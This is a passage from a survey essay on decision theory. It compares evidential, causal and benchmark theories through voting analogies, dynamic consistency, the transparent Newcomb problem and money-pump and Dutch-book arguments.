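EDT uses only one score from each self's ballot, the score she gives her own option. For option X, this score is U_X(X), which equals D(X), and the option with the highest score wins.

Benchmark theory also starts from U_X(X), but subtracts the average of all the scores on self X's ballot. Wedgwood's formula takes an average within each state. Weighting those averages by self X's probabilities for the states and adding them gives the average score on her ballot, so *Tournament Decision Theory* treats the two versions as notational variants. Wedgwood's exclusion of absurd options is equivalent to removing some candidates from the ballots before taking the average.

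Gallow's version of the Frustrater shows how much these rules can differ on the same ballots. The agent can take box A, box B or a certain $40. If the predictor expected the agent to take one of the boxes, she put $100 in the other. If she expected the agent to take the $40, she put $40 in each box. The predictor is right 80% of the time and equally likely to make either mistake.

| | Self A's score | Self B's score | Score from the self who takes the $40 |
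|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 14 | 84 | 42 |
| Take B | 84 | 14 | 42 |
| Take the $40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

EDT assigns a value of 14 to each box and 40 to the $40, so it recommends the $40. Benchmark theory subtracts the column averages (46, 46 and about 41.3) from these values, which gives −32 for each box and about −1.3 for the $40, so it also recommends the $40. CDT's scores depend on how likely the agent thinks she is to make each choice. If she thinks all three are equally likely, each box scores about 46.7 and the $40 scores 40. CDT never recommends the $40, whatever the probabilities.

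Yet if only box A and the $40 were available, and she thought she was equally likely to choose either, box A would score 28, the average of 14 and 42. CDT would then favour the $40, as it would if the only alternative were box B. The $40 is therefore what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, a candidate that beats each of the others in a two-way contest, but it loses when all three options are available.

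Adding box B adds a voter, self B, who scores A at 84 because she thinks the money is there. In an ordinary election, by contrast, a third candidate who changes the result usually does so by drawing votes away from a similar candidate.

Briggs begins with three groups of cases, and a different theory seems to go wrong in each. EDT seems wrong about medical Newcomb problems, in which a gene or lesion causes both a habit and an illness. CDT seems wrong about cases like Egan's. In the third group, benchmark theory seems wrong while EDT and CDT seem right. Three games from this literature reproduce the pattern, though they aren't Briggs's own examples.

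| | CDT, with all options equally likely | EDT | Benchmark theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gallow's two boxes | M | L | M |
| Gallow's Frustrater | A box | The $40 | The $40 |
| Buttons, $10 for red | Red | Red | Neither |

In the first game, EDT recommends box L even though both selves prefer box M. Self L's scores are 80 higher than self M's for both boxes, because self L expects to find more money whichever box she opens. The extra 80 gives no reason to prefer L to M. But EDT takes L's score from self L's ballot and M's score from self M's, so the 80 counts in L's favour.

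The other two theories remove the 80 in different ways. CDT uses both ballots to score each box, so the 80 cancels. Benchmark theory subtracts each self's average. This subtraction causes the trouble in the button game, where the self who presses neither button scores green at −40. That lowers her average to −10, so her own option scores above average even though it wins nothing.

### A conflict among the three boxes

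Briggs gives two necessary conditions for an adequate decision theory and proves that no theory can meet both. The argument below reconstructs that kind of conflict from Gallow's Utility Cycle. Neither the argument nor its two requirements are Briggs's.

1. If self X and self Y both score Y above X, the agent may not choose X when Y is available.
2. Every decision problem has at least one permissible option.

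The reason for the first requirement is that an agent who ends up with either X or Y will become one of these two selves, and both think Y is better.

Gallow's payoffs and probabilities give these scores.

| | Self A's score | Self B's score | Self C's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | 0 | −70 | 70 |
| Take B | 70 | 0 | −70 |
| Take C | −70 | 70 | 0 |

Self A's ballot is therefore B, A, C; self B's is C, B, A; and self C's is A, C, B. Selves A and B both prefer B to A, so the agent may not take A. Selves B and C both prefer C to B, so she may not take B. Selves A and C both prefer A to C, so she may not take C. So no option is permissible, which contradicts the second requirement.

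With only two options, the first requirement is the same as Minimal CDT. The earlier argument about these boxes relied on IIA to extend verdicts about two-box menus to the full menu. This argument doesn't involve smaller menus, so Gallow's revision of IIA doesn't block it. But someone who thinks that C's presence gives the agent a new reason to prefer A to B will probably reject the first requirement too.

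All three theories violate the first requirement. Each self scores her own box at 0, and the average of her scores for the three boxes is also 0, so EDT and benchmark theory both permit any box. CDT gives a definite answer if the agent thinks some choices are more likely than others. If her probabilities for taking A, B and C are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then A scores −7, B scores 21 and C scores −14. Under CDT she should therefore take B, even though self B and self C both prefer C to B.

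The reconstruction is weak because it ignores the third voter. Self C prefers A to B by 140, as much as the other two selves together prefer B to A. If we count all three selves equally, every box has a total of 0. A defender of the first requirement can reply that self C thinks the predictor probably expected C, and that the agent won't think this if she takes A or B. This is a good reason to ignore self C once the agent has ruled out C, but she hasn't done so while she is still choosing among all three boxes.

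We could instead require only that the agent never choose X when every self scores Y higher. The three boxes don't conflict with this weaker condition, because no box scores higher than another for all three selves. CDT always meets it, because if every self scores Y higher than X, Y also has the higher weighted average. EDT violates it in the two-box game. Benchmark theory violates it in the Semi-Frustrator unless dominated options are excluded, because every self scores pointing with the left hand $1 higher than pointing at the same box with the right. A causalist can therefore accept this condition without paradox, since the conflict comes from letting two selves overrule a third.

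### Do the scores remove the paradox?

In an online discussion of *Decision-Theoretic Paradoxes as Voting Paradoxes*, one commenter objected that the argument leaves out how strongly the selves prefer one option to another. Arrow's theorem concerns methods that use only rankings, and none of the three theories uses only rankings. The usual worry about comparing different people's scores doesn't apply, because all the selves have the agent's values, so a score of 70 means the same on every ballot.

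CDT avoids Arrow's theorem in the standard way, by averaging comparable scores. As long as the weights stay fixed and every self has some weight, the theorem doesn't show that CDT is defective.

However, the weights shift as the agent makes up her mind, because they are her probabilities for her own choices. Once the man in Damascus is certain that he will go to Aleppo, the self who goes to Aleppo has all the weight and is a dictator in Arrow's sense. That self votes for Damascus, so Aleppo loses because he is certain to choose it. In most elections, being certain to win doesn't make a candidate lose.

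A theory could keep its advice from changing during deliberation by combining the ballots without using these probabilities. But Gallow, in *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability*, argues that no plausible theory with stable advice satisfies Leonard Savage's Sure Thing Principle. Informally, if an agent would prefer X to Y on learning that some proposition is true, and also on learning that it is false, the principle requires her to prefer X to Y already.

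Another commenter defended Briggs by pointing out that the proof relies only on rankings but also applies to agents who have scores, which makes the result stronger. Whether this is a good defence depends on whether the conditions allow a theory to use the scores. Arrow's pairwise independence allows a theory to use only the voters' rankings of the two options, so a theory that uses scores rejects one of his conditions. The first requirement in the reconstruction allows a theory to use the scores in any way, provided that it never permits an option when the two selves concerned both prefer the same alternative. No calculation with the scores can satisfy that requirement in the three-box case and still leave an option permissible.

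Gallow's own theory uses scores to break cycles of preference. It adapts Tideman's voting system by replacing the size of X's majority over Y with N(X, Y), which is X's margin minus Y's, so the agent can drop the weakest preference in a cycle. But among the three boxes, N is 140 for B over A, for C over B and for A over C, so there is no weakest preference.

These three preferences can be listed in six orders, and each box ranks first in two of them, so Gallow's rule for ties permits all three boxes. This seems sensible, but it means that the agent may take a box even when both of the selves concerned prefer the same alternative.

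### Who should have a vote?

At most one of these selves will ever exist. In a public election, people who voted for losing candidates still live under the result, but in Briggs's elections only the winning option's self does. An evidentialist might conclude that self M should not score L at all, since she would never be the one who took L.

A causalist doesn't need to believe that merely possible people have claims on the agent. The weighted sum in CDT is the agent's present estimate of U(X), written out by cases, and calling it an election gives her no further reason to follow it. The requirement to respect unanimous ballots also makes sense without voters. It forbids choosing an option when the agent knows that, whatever she chooses, she will think the same alternative would have been better. The first requirement in the reconstruction is harder to defend without voters because it involves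 excluding one of the selves, which requires some account of which selves count.

*Tournament Decision Theory* adopts Briggs's idea that the options act as both candidates and voters, which can have strange results. In its case Brother in Babylon, all three selves rank Babylon last, yet if their votes have equal weight, the vote of the self who goes there makes Damascus win. Removing Babylon therefore removes the deciding vote, whereas removing a candidate with no chance of winning a public election leaves the electorate unchanged. CDT avoids this problem if the agent is nearly certain that she won't go to Babylon, because that self then has almost no weight.

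Duplicate options raise a related difficulty. In Gallow's case Cake in Damascus, the agent's fairy godmother has left a cake in the city where she predicted the agent would go. She is right 90% of the time about people who go to Damascus and 60% of the time about people who go to Aleppo. If finding the cake is worth 10, the scores are as follows.

| | Score from the self in Aleppo | Score from the self in Damascus |
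|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 6 | 1 |
| Go to Damascus | 4 | 9 |

If the agent thinks she is equally likely to go to either city, CDT scores Damascus at 6.5 and Aleppo at 3.5. Now suppose that there are five equally good roads to Aleppo and one to Damascus, and that she thinks she is equally likely to take each road. The five selves who go to Aleppo have five-sixths of the weight between them. Each road to Aleppo scores about 5.2 and the road to Damascus about 4.8, so CDT now recommends Aleppo. Gallow thinks no reasonable theory should let duplicate options change which city it recommends.

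A causalist could answer that when one route is divided into five, each new route should get a fifth of the original probability, which would leave the total weight of the Aleppo selves unchanged. This answer works if the agent picks a city first and then a road. But the probabilities are supposed to describe what she expects to do, and she might not choose in that order.

A more basic objection from the online discussion is that Jeffrey's slogan is bad advice. Someone who takes a highly addictive drug may become a person who is delighted to have taken it, but that is not a good reason to take it. A defender of Briggs replied that the paper is mainly about choices that change the agent's beliefs but not her preferences. This reply is good because the addict has new desires, whereas self L and self M have the same desires and have each learned one fact about what the agent chose.

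The objector accepted the reply but compared the smoking lesion, a standard medical Newcomb problem, to taking the drug. A lesion causes both smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. The self who doesn't smoke is happier because she thinks she probably has no lesion, and an agent who abstains to become her is pursuing a pleasant state of mind that does nothing for her health. This criticism of EDT seems right, because EDT counts how satisfied each self is with her own position. It doesn't apply to CDT, because both selves agree that the agent would be better off smoking.

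The drug case is harder to set aside for someone who wants a single theory for both kinds of change. *Tournament Decision Theory* treats Death in Damascus as one instance of a wider problem, in which a choice affects the standard for judging it. The choice may do this by changing the evidence, as in Death in Damascus, or by changing the facts that matter. For example, suppose parents ought to do what is best for their own children, and a couple must choose which of two children to adopt. Whichever child they adopt becomes the one whose welfare counts. Podgorski hopes that one method will handle both kinds of case. But a method that gives the self in Aleppo a vote would presumably also give the addict one, and would then need some reason to discount her vote.

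### How often the ballots disagree

Briggs argues that most decisions resemble elections in which every voter has the same preferences, and that all plausible voting rules and decision rules agree in such cases. Briggs therefore doesn't think the theorem shows that decision theories usually fail. The argument relies on the tickle defence, according to which an agent who can observe her own inclinations may learn nothing more about the state from her choice.

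If that is so, the agreement is easy to prove. Suppose all the selves agree on a score, u(X), for each option X. CDT's weighted average is then u(X), whatever the weights, and so is EDT's score. Benchmark theory subtracts the average of the options' scores, which is the same on every ballot, so it ranks the options in the same order.

This proof requires the selves to agree on the scores as well as the ranking. In Gallow's two-box game, the selves' ballots rank the boxes in the same order but give them different scores, and EDT picks the box that both selves rank second. So how often the theories conflict depends on how often the agent's choice would tell her something new about the state. The impossibility proof doesn't show how often this happens, because it needs only one case where the ballots conflict.

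One commenter objected that the result doesn't distinguish CDT from "evil-CDT", a rule that always picks the option CDT ranks lowest. Briggs's defender answered that the two conditions are only necessary ones, so both theories can fail them without being equally bad, and comparing imperfect theories requires a different test. Ordinary decisions provide such a test, because evil-CDT gives bad advice even when the ballots are identical. Both of the walker's selves prefer taking the umbrella, and CDT, EDT and benchmark theory all tell her to take it, but evil-CDT tells her to leave it at home.

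## Dynamic consistency

In Briggs's elections, the agent's choice determines which of her possible selves comes to exist. When she makes several choices over time, her selves exist one after another, and a later self can abandon an earlier self's plan. A plan specifies what she will do in every situation she might reach. Dynamic consistency requires her to keep to the plan she judged best at the start, unless her values change or she learns something unforeseen.

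### Naive, sophisticated and resolute choice

Pettigrew (2021), in *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, gives an example in which the best plan is hard to keep. At 1 pm, someone would most like to spend five minutes on social media. Her second choice is to stay off it, and her last is to spend half an hour on it. But she knows that once she has logged on, she will want to stay on for half an hour.

A naive chooser takes the first step of the plan that looks best without considering whether she will take the later ones, so she logs on and loses half an hour. A sophisticated chooser predicts her later choices and picks the best option given that prediction, so she stays off. A resolute chooser adopts the best plan and sticks to it, so she logs on and leaves after five minutes.

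Only the resolute chooser gets what she wanted at 1 pm. Pettigrew objects that someone who once adopted a plan for her whole life could never act on new preferences, and that it isn't clear why "the dead hand of the past" should bind her. This is a good objection when her values change, as they do here. It is weaker in the cases that dynamic consistency covers, where her values stay the same.

A sophisticated chooser always carries out the plan she adopts, because she only adopts plans she expects to follow. But if she expects to abandon the best plan, she settles for another at the start, so she isn't dynamically consistent in the sense used here.

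### Hammond's argument

EDT and CDT both score options by expected value. One defence of this practice is that an agent who does anything else will sometimes abandon her own plans. In the best-known version, *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (Hammond 1988) argues for the independence axiom. Under this axiom, an agent who prefers X to Y must also prefer a gamble that gives her X with probability p, and otherwise Z, to the same gamble with Y in place of X.

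Many people violate this axiom in an example that Maurice Allais published in 1953. Someone draws one of 100 tickets, and the prizes are in millions of dollars.

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 5 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 1 | 1 |

People often prefer B to A because B is safe, and C to D because the much larger prize seems worth the extra 1% risk. No assignment of values to the prizes fits both preferences. Let u(x) be the value of winning x million. Preferring B to A requires 0.11u(1) to be greater than 0.1u(5) + 0.01u(0), and preferring C to D requires it to be smaller.

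Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) adapts the economist Mark Machina's version of the Allais problem, in which the agent chooses partway through the draw. She first learns whether the ticket is one of the first 89. If it is, she gets the prize for those tickets. Otherwise, she chooses between a certain $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. This choice is the same whether she began with A and B or with C and D. If she takes the certain million both times, she abandons her plan to get C, and if she gambles both times, she abandons her plan to get B.

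The general argument needs three assumptions:

1. Separability: what the agent chooses at any point depends only on what still lies ahead of her.
2. Dynamic consistency: she carries out the plan she judged best at the start.
3. She values a plan as she would value a single gamble with the same prizes and probabilities.

Suppose she prefers X to Y. She has a chance p of reaching a choice between them, and will otherwise get Z. Separability implies that she will take X if she reaches the choice. Dynamic consistency then implies that taking X was part of the plan she judged best. The third assumption implies that she therefore prefers the gamble on X and Z to the gamble on Y and Z, which is what independence requires. Hammond derives the whole of expected utility theory by adding that the agent's rule covers every finite decision tree, always permits at least one option, and never changes its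 verdict abruptly when the probabilities change slightly.

Conversely, *Implementing Resolute Choice Under Uncertainty* (Jaffray 2013) shows that an agent who maximises expected value and updates her probabilities by Bayes' rule meets the first two conditions. The expected value of her plan is the average of its expected values in the branches, weighted by the branches' probabilities, so whatever is best within a branch is also best for the plan.

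### What might have happened

Machina and the philosopher Edward McClennen keep dynamic consistency and reject separability. In *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, Machina (1989) imagines a mother with one treat and two children. She doesn't mind which child gets it, but would rather toss a coin than hand it to either. After the toss, the losing child asks her to toss again, since she prefers tossing to choosing a child herself. She faces the same options as before the first toss, but she can sensibly refuse because that child has already had a chance.

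Likewise, an agent with Allais's preferences can gamble after escaping an 89% risk of getting nothing, but take the million if the branch she missed would also have paid a million. Machina holds that the risks she has borne still shape her preferences. McClennen's resolute agent carries out her plan because her earlier and later selves can do better by cooperating.

Hammond answers that the description of the consequences should include anything relevant to the decision. Giving a child the treat after a fair toss is then a different consequence from giving it to the same child without a toss. This explains the mother's preference well, but the same method can be used to defend almost any pattern of choice, as it was for the diner who switched to chicken. Thoma points out that we can also imagine someone who cares only about money and still has Allais's preferences.

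Such an agent might prefer to be sophisticated, and so keep separability, but this can lead her to choose a dominated plan. Jaffray's example uses an urn with 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The agent dislikes unknown probabilities, so she prefers a bet that pays $100 on red to one that pays $100 on black or one that pays $100 on yellow, even if the other bet also pays $2 for certain. She can go up or down. If she goes up, someone tosses a coin. After heads she bets on red or black, and after tails on red or yellow, with the extra $2 if she doesn't choose red. If she goes down, she gets $1 for certain, plus $100 if the coin lands heads and the ball is black, or if the coin lands tails and the ball is yellow.

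She foresees that if she goes up, she will bet on red whether the coin lands heads or tails, and that bet is worth about $33.33. Going down gives her $1 plus a one-third chance of $100, because the coin toss cancels out the unknown proportions, so she goes down. But going up and betting on black after heads and yellow after tails would have left her exactly $1 better off whatever happened.

Thoma argues that Hammond's argument fails whether the agent values prospects for their own sake or values only the final outcomes. In the first case, she chooses what she values at each step, and it's hard to see what is irrational about changing her mind. In the second, changing her mind can be irrational, but nothing prevents her from keeping to her plan. This seems right as a reply to the claim that only expected utility maximization is rational, but it doesn't help someone who has Allais's preferences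 and wants both separability and dynamic consistency.

### Transparent boxes

In Hammond's decision trees, the chance of reaching each branch doesn't depend on what the agent would do there. When a predictor is involved, the chance can depend on what she would do, and then even an agent who maximises expected value may abandon her plan.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, discuss Gary Drescher's version of Newcomb's problem, in which both boxes are transparent. One box holds $1,000. A predictor who is right 99% of the time has put $1 million in the other if and only if she expected the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. The agent has no reason to leave the $1,000 if the other box is empty, so the plans worth considering differ only in whether the agent takes the $1,000 when both boxes are full.

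| Plan on seeing the million | Chance of seeing it | Payoff if she does | Payoff if she doesn't | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the $1,000 | 0.99 | $1,000,000 | $1,000 | $990,010 |
| Take both | 0.01 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $11,000 |

Before the prediction, EDT and CDT agree that leaving the $1,000 is the better plan. For an evidentialist, having this plan is evidence of a full box, and for a causalist, adopting it in time helps to bring about a full box. Now consider three requirements:

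1. The agent carries out the plan she judged best before the prediction.
2. She never chooses an option when she is certain that another available option would pay her more.
3. Every decision problem has at least one permissible option.

If she sees the million, the first requirement rules out taking both boxes, and the second rules out leaving the $1,000, since she can see that taking both pays $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000. Neither option is then permissible, so no theory that agrees with the initial ranking can meet all three requirements.

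This conflict is harder to dismiss than the one in Gallow's game, where evidentialists rejected dominance. The second requirement here is weaker than dominance, and EDT meets it, because once the agent knows what the boxes hold, D is just the amount of money in view. U is the same amount, so both theories tell her to take both boxes and abandon the plan. Her values haven't changed, and she knew she might see the million, so neither of the usual excuses for changing plans applies.

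A causalist and an evidentialist abandon the plan at different times. Once the predictor has acted, the causalist prefers to take both boxes even before she looks inside, because doing so is worth $1,000 more whether or not the million is there. The evidentialist still prefers to leave the $1,000 at that point, and changes her mind only when she sees what the boxes contain.

Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to Derek Parfit's case of a hitchhiker dying in the desert. A driver will rescue her only if she will pay $1,000 once they reach the city, and the driver detects lies with 99% accuracy. Under both EDT and CDT, she would keep her money once in the city, so the driver sees that she won't pay and leaves her behind. Many people think she should pay, though most think an agent facing two full boxes should take both. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that the different descriptions mislead us. But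 they also mention that refusing to pay would betray someone who saved her life. This reason to pay has nothing to do with plans, so the case supports the first requirement less than it seems to.

One could also blame the agent's circumstances. Arntzenius, Elga and John Hawthorne hold that a theory isn't at fault if its followers do badly only when they can't bind themselves to a plan. Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, replies that this amounts to saying the followers would do better in some other situation. This excuse would be good if every theory did badly without binding, but some don't.

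### Two sequential versions of EDT

An evidentialist might hope to stick to the plan by evaluating whole policies instead of single options. A policy is a plan in the form of a rule that specifies what the agent does next given what she has observed. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018) show that EDT has two natural extensions to a series of choices. The action version treats only the agent's next action as evidence about the world. The policy version also treats her later actions under the policy as evidence. Everitt et al. prove that the distinction makes no difference to CDT, because CDT treats actions as interventions, and future interventions provide no evidence about what is already the case.

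In one example, half of all agents have a parasite that makes them like cats. Seeing a doctor cures it and has a utility of −4, while leaving it untreated has a utility of −10. An agent who doesn't see the doctor meets a kitten with probability 0.2 if she is infected and 1 if she isn't. Infected agents then pet it 80% of the time and healthy ones 20% of the time. Petting adds a utility of 1, but both versions of EDT advise against it because it is evidence of infection. Skipping the doctor and not petting has an expected utility of about −4.3 on the action version and −3.5 on the policy version. An agent who follows the action version therefore sees the doctor, since −4 is better than −4.3. One who follows the policy version doesn't, because she takes the fact that she wouldn't pet a kitten as evidence that she is healthy.

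The second figure depends on the model's assumption that an agent who meets no kitten still makes a second, pointless choice that counts as evidence. Without that choice, the policy version would give −5.1, and she would see the doctor too. But if the evidence is how she would respond to a kitten, whether or not she meets one, her chance of infection is only 0.2, so skipping the doctor is worth −2. The policy version therefore needs a precise account of what it means to learn one's policy.

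Everitt and colleagues also let the agent look into the closed box in the ordinary Newcomb problem. These are the values of four policies when the predictor is 99% reliable and the box is initially as likely to be full as empty.

| | Action version of EDT | Policy version of EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, then take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, then take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
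| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

The policy version ranks looking and then taking one box at least as high as any other policy. But Everitt and colleagues allow only policies that the agent will still favour when the time comes, and after looking she will favour taking both boxes. Both kinds of evidentialist are therefore sophisticated choosers who refuse to look. When the boxes are transparent, they can't avoid looking, and they take both.

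### Keeping the plan

To leave the $1,000, the agent must keep evaluating policies by the beliefs she had before she saw the boxes. Meacham's cohesive decision theory works this way. A strategy assigns an option to every decision problem the agent could face, and she should follow the strategy with the highest expected value by her initial beliefs and values. Unlike McClennen's agent, she needs neither willpower nor a plan made beforehand.

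Meacham answers the objection that an agent should act on her current beliefs by arguing that she does use them, since the option her strategy prescribes depends on them. They just don't affect which strategy is best. It is less clear which beliefs count as initial. An agent's first beliefs as an infant seem an arbitrary choice, so Meacham prefers the beliefs she ought to have if she had no evidence. The rule also has a causal version, but this favours leaving the $1,000 only if her strategy can influence the prediction, which it can't do if the predictor acted before she was born.

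Wei Dai's updateless decision theory (2009) also selects a policy without first updating on what the agent observes. The functional decision theory of Yudkowsky and Soares gets the same result by treating the agent's choice as the output of a mathematical function that the predictor has also computed. Two calculators will likewise give the same answer to 6,288 + 1,048, though neither affects the other. So when the agent considers taking both boxes, she supposes that the function has a different output, and that she would then probably have seen an empty box. This gives the two expected values in the table of plans, even though she can see the million. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they have no general method for working out what else would be different if a function's output were different.

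They also argue that if it is rational to commit to an action in advance, it is rational to act as though one had. But a commitment works by removing an option or penalizing it, and the agent in front of the boxes can still take both without penalty. Hoefer and Viger (2019), in *The philosopher's paradox*, defend taking one box in the ordinary problem by comparing a decision to a golf swing, which must include a follow-through after the ball has gone. The comparison explains why someone who intends to stop short will swing badly, but not why a golfer who has already hit the ball well should finish the swing if finishing costs her $1,000.

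The cost can be much larger than that. If the first box held $900,000, the plan to leave it behind would still be worth $999,000 at the start, against $910,000 for taking both. All these theories except the causal version of Meacham's rule would then have the agent leave behind $900,000 that she can see, regardless of when the prediction was made. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that nearly everyone inclined to take both boxes finds one of them empty. That is a good reason to want, before the prediction, to be inclined to leave the first box, but the agent who sees the million already knows that her box is full. In Gallow's game, evidentialists could at least agree with causalists that anyone who saw the contents should take M. Someone who keeps the plan here has to reject the corresponding claim that an agent who sees the contents should take both boxes.

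## Money pumps and Dutch books against causal and evidential theories

An agent who takes both transparent boxes abandons her plan, but she gains $1,000 by doing so. An agent whose choices lose her money for nothing is harder to excuse. A money pump causes such a loss through a series of trades. A Dutch book causes it through a set of bets that the agent would accept individually but that together guarantee a loss. Philosophers have constructed both kinds of argument against both CDT and EDT.

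### What an exploitation argument must show

An agent can choose well and still end up with less money than someone else. *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) points out that every decision theory does worse than some rival in a problem that pays people just for following the rival. An exploitation argument therefore has to show that the agent gives up money she could have kept by choosing differently in the same situation. Newcomb's problem doesn't show this about causalists, because they pay nothing to play.

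The trader must also have no unfair advantage. Briggs (2009), in *Partial Belief and Expert Testimony*, imagines someone who thinks there is a 50% chance of rain. She would pay $5 for a ticket worth $10 if it rains, and $5 for one worth $10 if it stays dry. A seller who knows tomorrow's weather can always sell her the losing ticket, but her loss shows only that she doesn't know how he picks the tickets. Briggs therefore requires that the agent would still accept the bets if she knew the whole arrangement.

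### The Adversarial Offer

In Oesterheld and Conitzer's main case, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may buy one or neither. Yesterday the seller predicted her choice with 75% reliability and put $3 in each box he expected her not to buy. The table gives her net gain in dollars.

| | He predicted box 1 | He predicted box 2 | He predicted no purchase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy box 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
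| Buy box 2 | 2 | −1 | 2 |
| Buy nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Whichever box she buys has only a 25% chance of holding $3, so D is 0.25 × 3 − 1 = −0.25 for each box, and an evidentialist buys nothing.

CDT uses the buyer's unconditional probability that each box is full. At least one box is full whatever the seller predicted, so these two probabilities add up to at least 1. At least one of the boxes therefore has a 50% or greater chance of being full, which makes it worth at least $1.50, and U for buying it is at least 0.50. A causalist therefore buys a box, and the seller makes an average of 25 cents. Further deliberation doesn't help her, because one of the boxes is worth at least $1.50 whatever she expects to do. Once she has paid, she agrees with the seller that her box is worth only 75 cents.

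The case closely resembles the Frustrater. A causalist who chose a box there only missed a better prize, whereas here she pays someone who has a reason to set up the game.

The seller doesn't need to predict much better than the 50% he would get by guessing at random. If he is right 51% of the time, he can put $2.02 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer then values at least one box at $1.01 or more, but the box she buys is worth about 99 cents on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds against people.

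### Paying to avoid the offer

So far the buyer loses only on average. Letting her return the box for a small fee may not guarantee the seller a profit. She regrets the purchase as soon as she makes it, so if she knows about the refund, she may foresee using it and not buy a box. Oesterheld and Conitzer therefore add a choice before the sale. The seller makes his prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, he offers to cancel the sale if she pays him 20 cents. She can't commit on Monday to what she will do on Tuesday.

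On Monday, she treats her purchase on Tuesday as an event to predict, like the weather. She is sure that she will buy a box and 75% confident that it will be empty. Refusing Monday's offer is therefore worth −$0.25 to her and accepting it is worth −$0.20, so she accepts. This makes her $0.20 loss certain, because the payment ends the game. If she had refused and then bought nothing, she would have lost nothing, whatever the seller predicted.

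An evidentialist who knew she would follow CDT on Tuesday would also pay on Monday, so the payment is sensible given what she expects to do next. If she makes a mistake, it is the purchase she is paying to avoid.

### A side bet on survival

Demski's *Dutch-Booking CDT* derives a sure loss from Death in Damascus, with Death as a perfect predictor. As the agent chooses a city, she can add a side bet that costs 1 and pays 3 if she survives. Suppose she thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city. The side bet then has a causal expected value of 0.5 × 3 − 1 = 0.5, so she adds it. Once she has chosen, she is certain that Death is in her city, so she accepts 0.5 in return for a promise to pay 3 if she survives. The two payments of 3 cancel, so she loses 0.5 whether she lives or dies.

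She can foresee all this, but the second offer will come whether or not she takes the first, so it gives her no reason to refuse the side bet. She also knows beforehand that she will sell the bet at a loss whichever city she chooses. This weakens the reply that she learns which city she has chosen before the second trade, and that new information can justify selling a bet at a loss. Nor did she ever believe that she would survive. CDT values the side bet by supposing that she goes to a particular city without changing her opinion about where Death is.

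Demski concludes that the causal and evidential expectations of an action should be equal whenever the agent gives that action positive probability. For a given difference between the two expectations, the possible loss shrinks as the action becomes less probable, and it is zero for actions she is certain not to take. This conclusion goes beyond the example. Adding a bet can change which action is best, and a general proof has to rule this out, perhaps by keeping the bets very small.

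### A sure loss that deliberation can prevent

Arif Ahmed's Psycho Insurance, which Schwarz examines in *A dutch book against CDT?*, is less successful against CDT. An agent may press a button. Pressing it costs her $1 if a reliable predictor expected her to press, and wins her $1 if he didn't. Afterwards she may bet that he predicted correctly, winning $0.50 if he did and losing $1.50 if he didn't. She will accept this bet, since she trusts the predictor. If she presses and then bets, she loses $0.50 in total whether or not he predicted correctly.

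| | He predicted pressing | He predicted not pressing |
|---|---|---|
| Press, then bet | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Don't press, then bet | −$1.50 | $0.50 |

If she starts out more than 50% confident that he predicted pressing, pressing has the higher U, even though it guarantees a loss of 50 cents. Schwarz replies that she shouldn't act on those starting beliefs. Not pressing is stable, because if she becomes sure she won't press, she expects to win 50 cents and has no reason to change her mind. Pressing may be stable too, but it is worth less. A version of CDT that selects the best stable state therefore avoids the loss.

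In the Adversarial Offer, deliberation can't protect her in this way, because buying nothing is not ratifiable. If she were sure she would buy nothing, each box would probably hold $3, and she would want to buy one.

### An evidentialist pays for ignorance

Evidentialists escape the Adversarial Offer but will pay to avoid information. Suppose the agent in Gallow's two-box game can either learn what the boxes contain before she chooses or pay $60 to stay ignorant. If she learns the contents, she will take M whatever they are, and D(M) is 20. If she stays ignorant, she will take L, which is worth 90 − 60 = 30 after the payment. Since 30 is more than 20, she pays the $60.

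Gallow, who credits the argument to Wells, illustrates it with a case in which she plays on behalf of an orphan named Oliver. Oliver can see into the boxes and begs her to take M. She believes M is better for him, yet she spends $60 of his money to stop him from telling her what he sees.

Whatever the predictor did, finding out and taking M would have left Oliver $70 better off than paying and taking L. But agents who pay leave with $30 on average, while those who find out and take M leave with $20. An evidentialist who trusts averages won't regard the $60 as a loss. She should be more worried that she ranks a third plan, finding out and then taking L, above both. That plan has a D of 90, and she pays $60 only because she knows she wouldn't carry it out. Her reason for paying is much like the causalist's on Monday, but she still expects to come out ahead.

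Gallow adds that anyone who uses this kind of argument against EDT must also give up Minimal CDT, since the causalist who pays $60 to switch boxes in Utility Cycle is open to the same complaint. (Arntzenius's baseball bets also cost an evidentialist money, but only on average.)

### Sleeping Beauty

Other Dutch books don't involve a predictor. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. They wake her on Monday. If the coin landed tails, they then make her forget that awakening and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, she can't tell which day it is. Halfers think her probability for heads should then be 1/2, because she knew all along that she would wake. Thirders think it should be 1/3, because in a long run of experiments about a third of the awakenings would follow heads.

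The table gives one Dutch book from Christopher Hitchcock and one from Briggs. In each, Beauty gets the second bet every time she wakes.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Hitchcock's bet on Sunday | −15 | 15 |
| Hitchcock's bet at each awakening | 10 | −10 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |
| Briggs's bet on Sunday | 15 | −15 |
| Briggs's bet at each awakening | −20 | 5 |
| Total | −5 | −5 |

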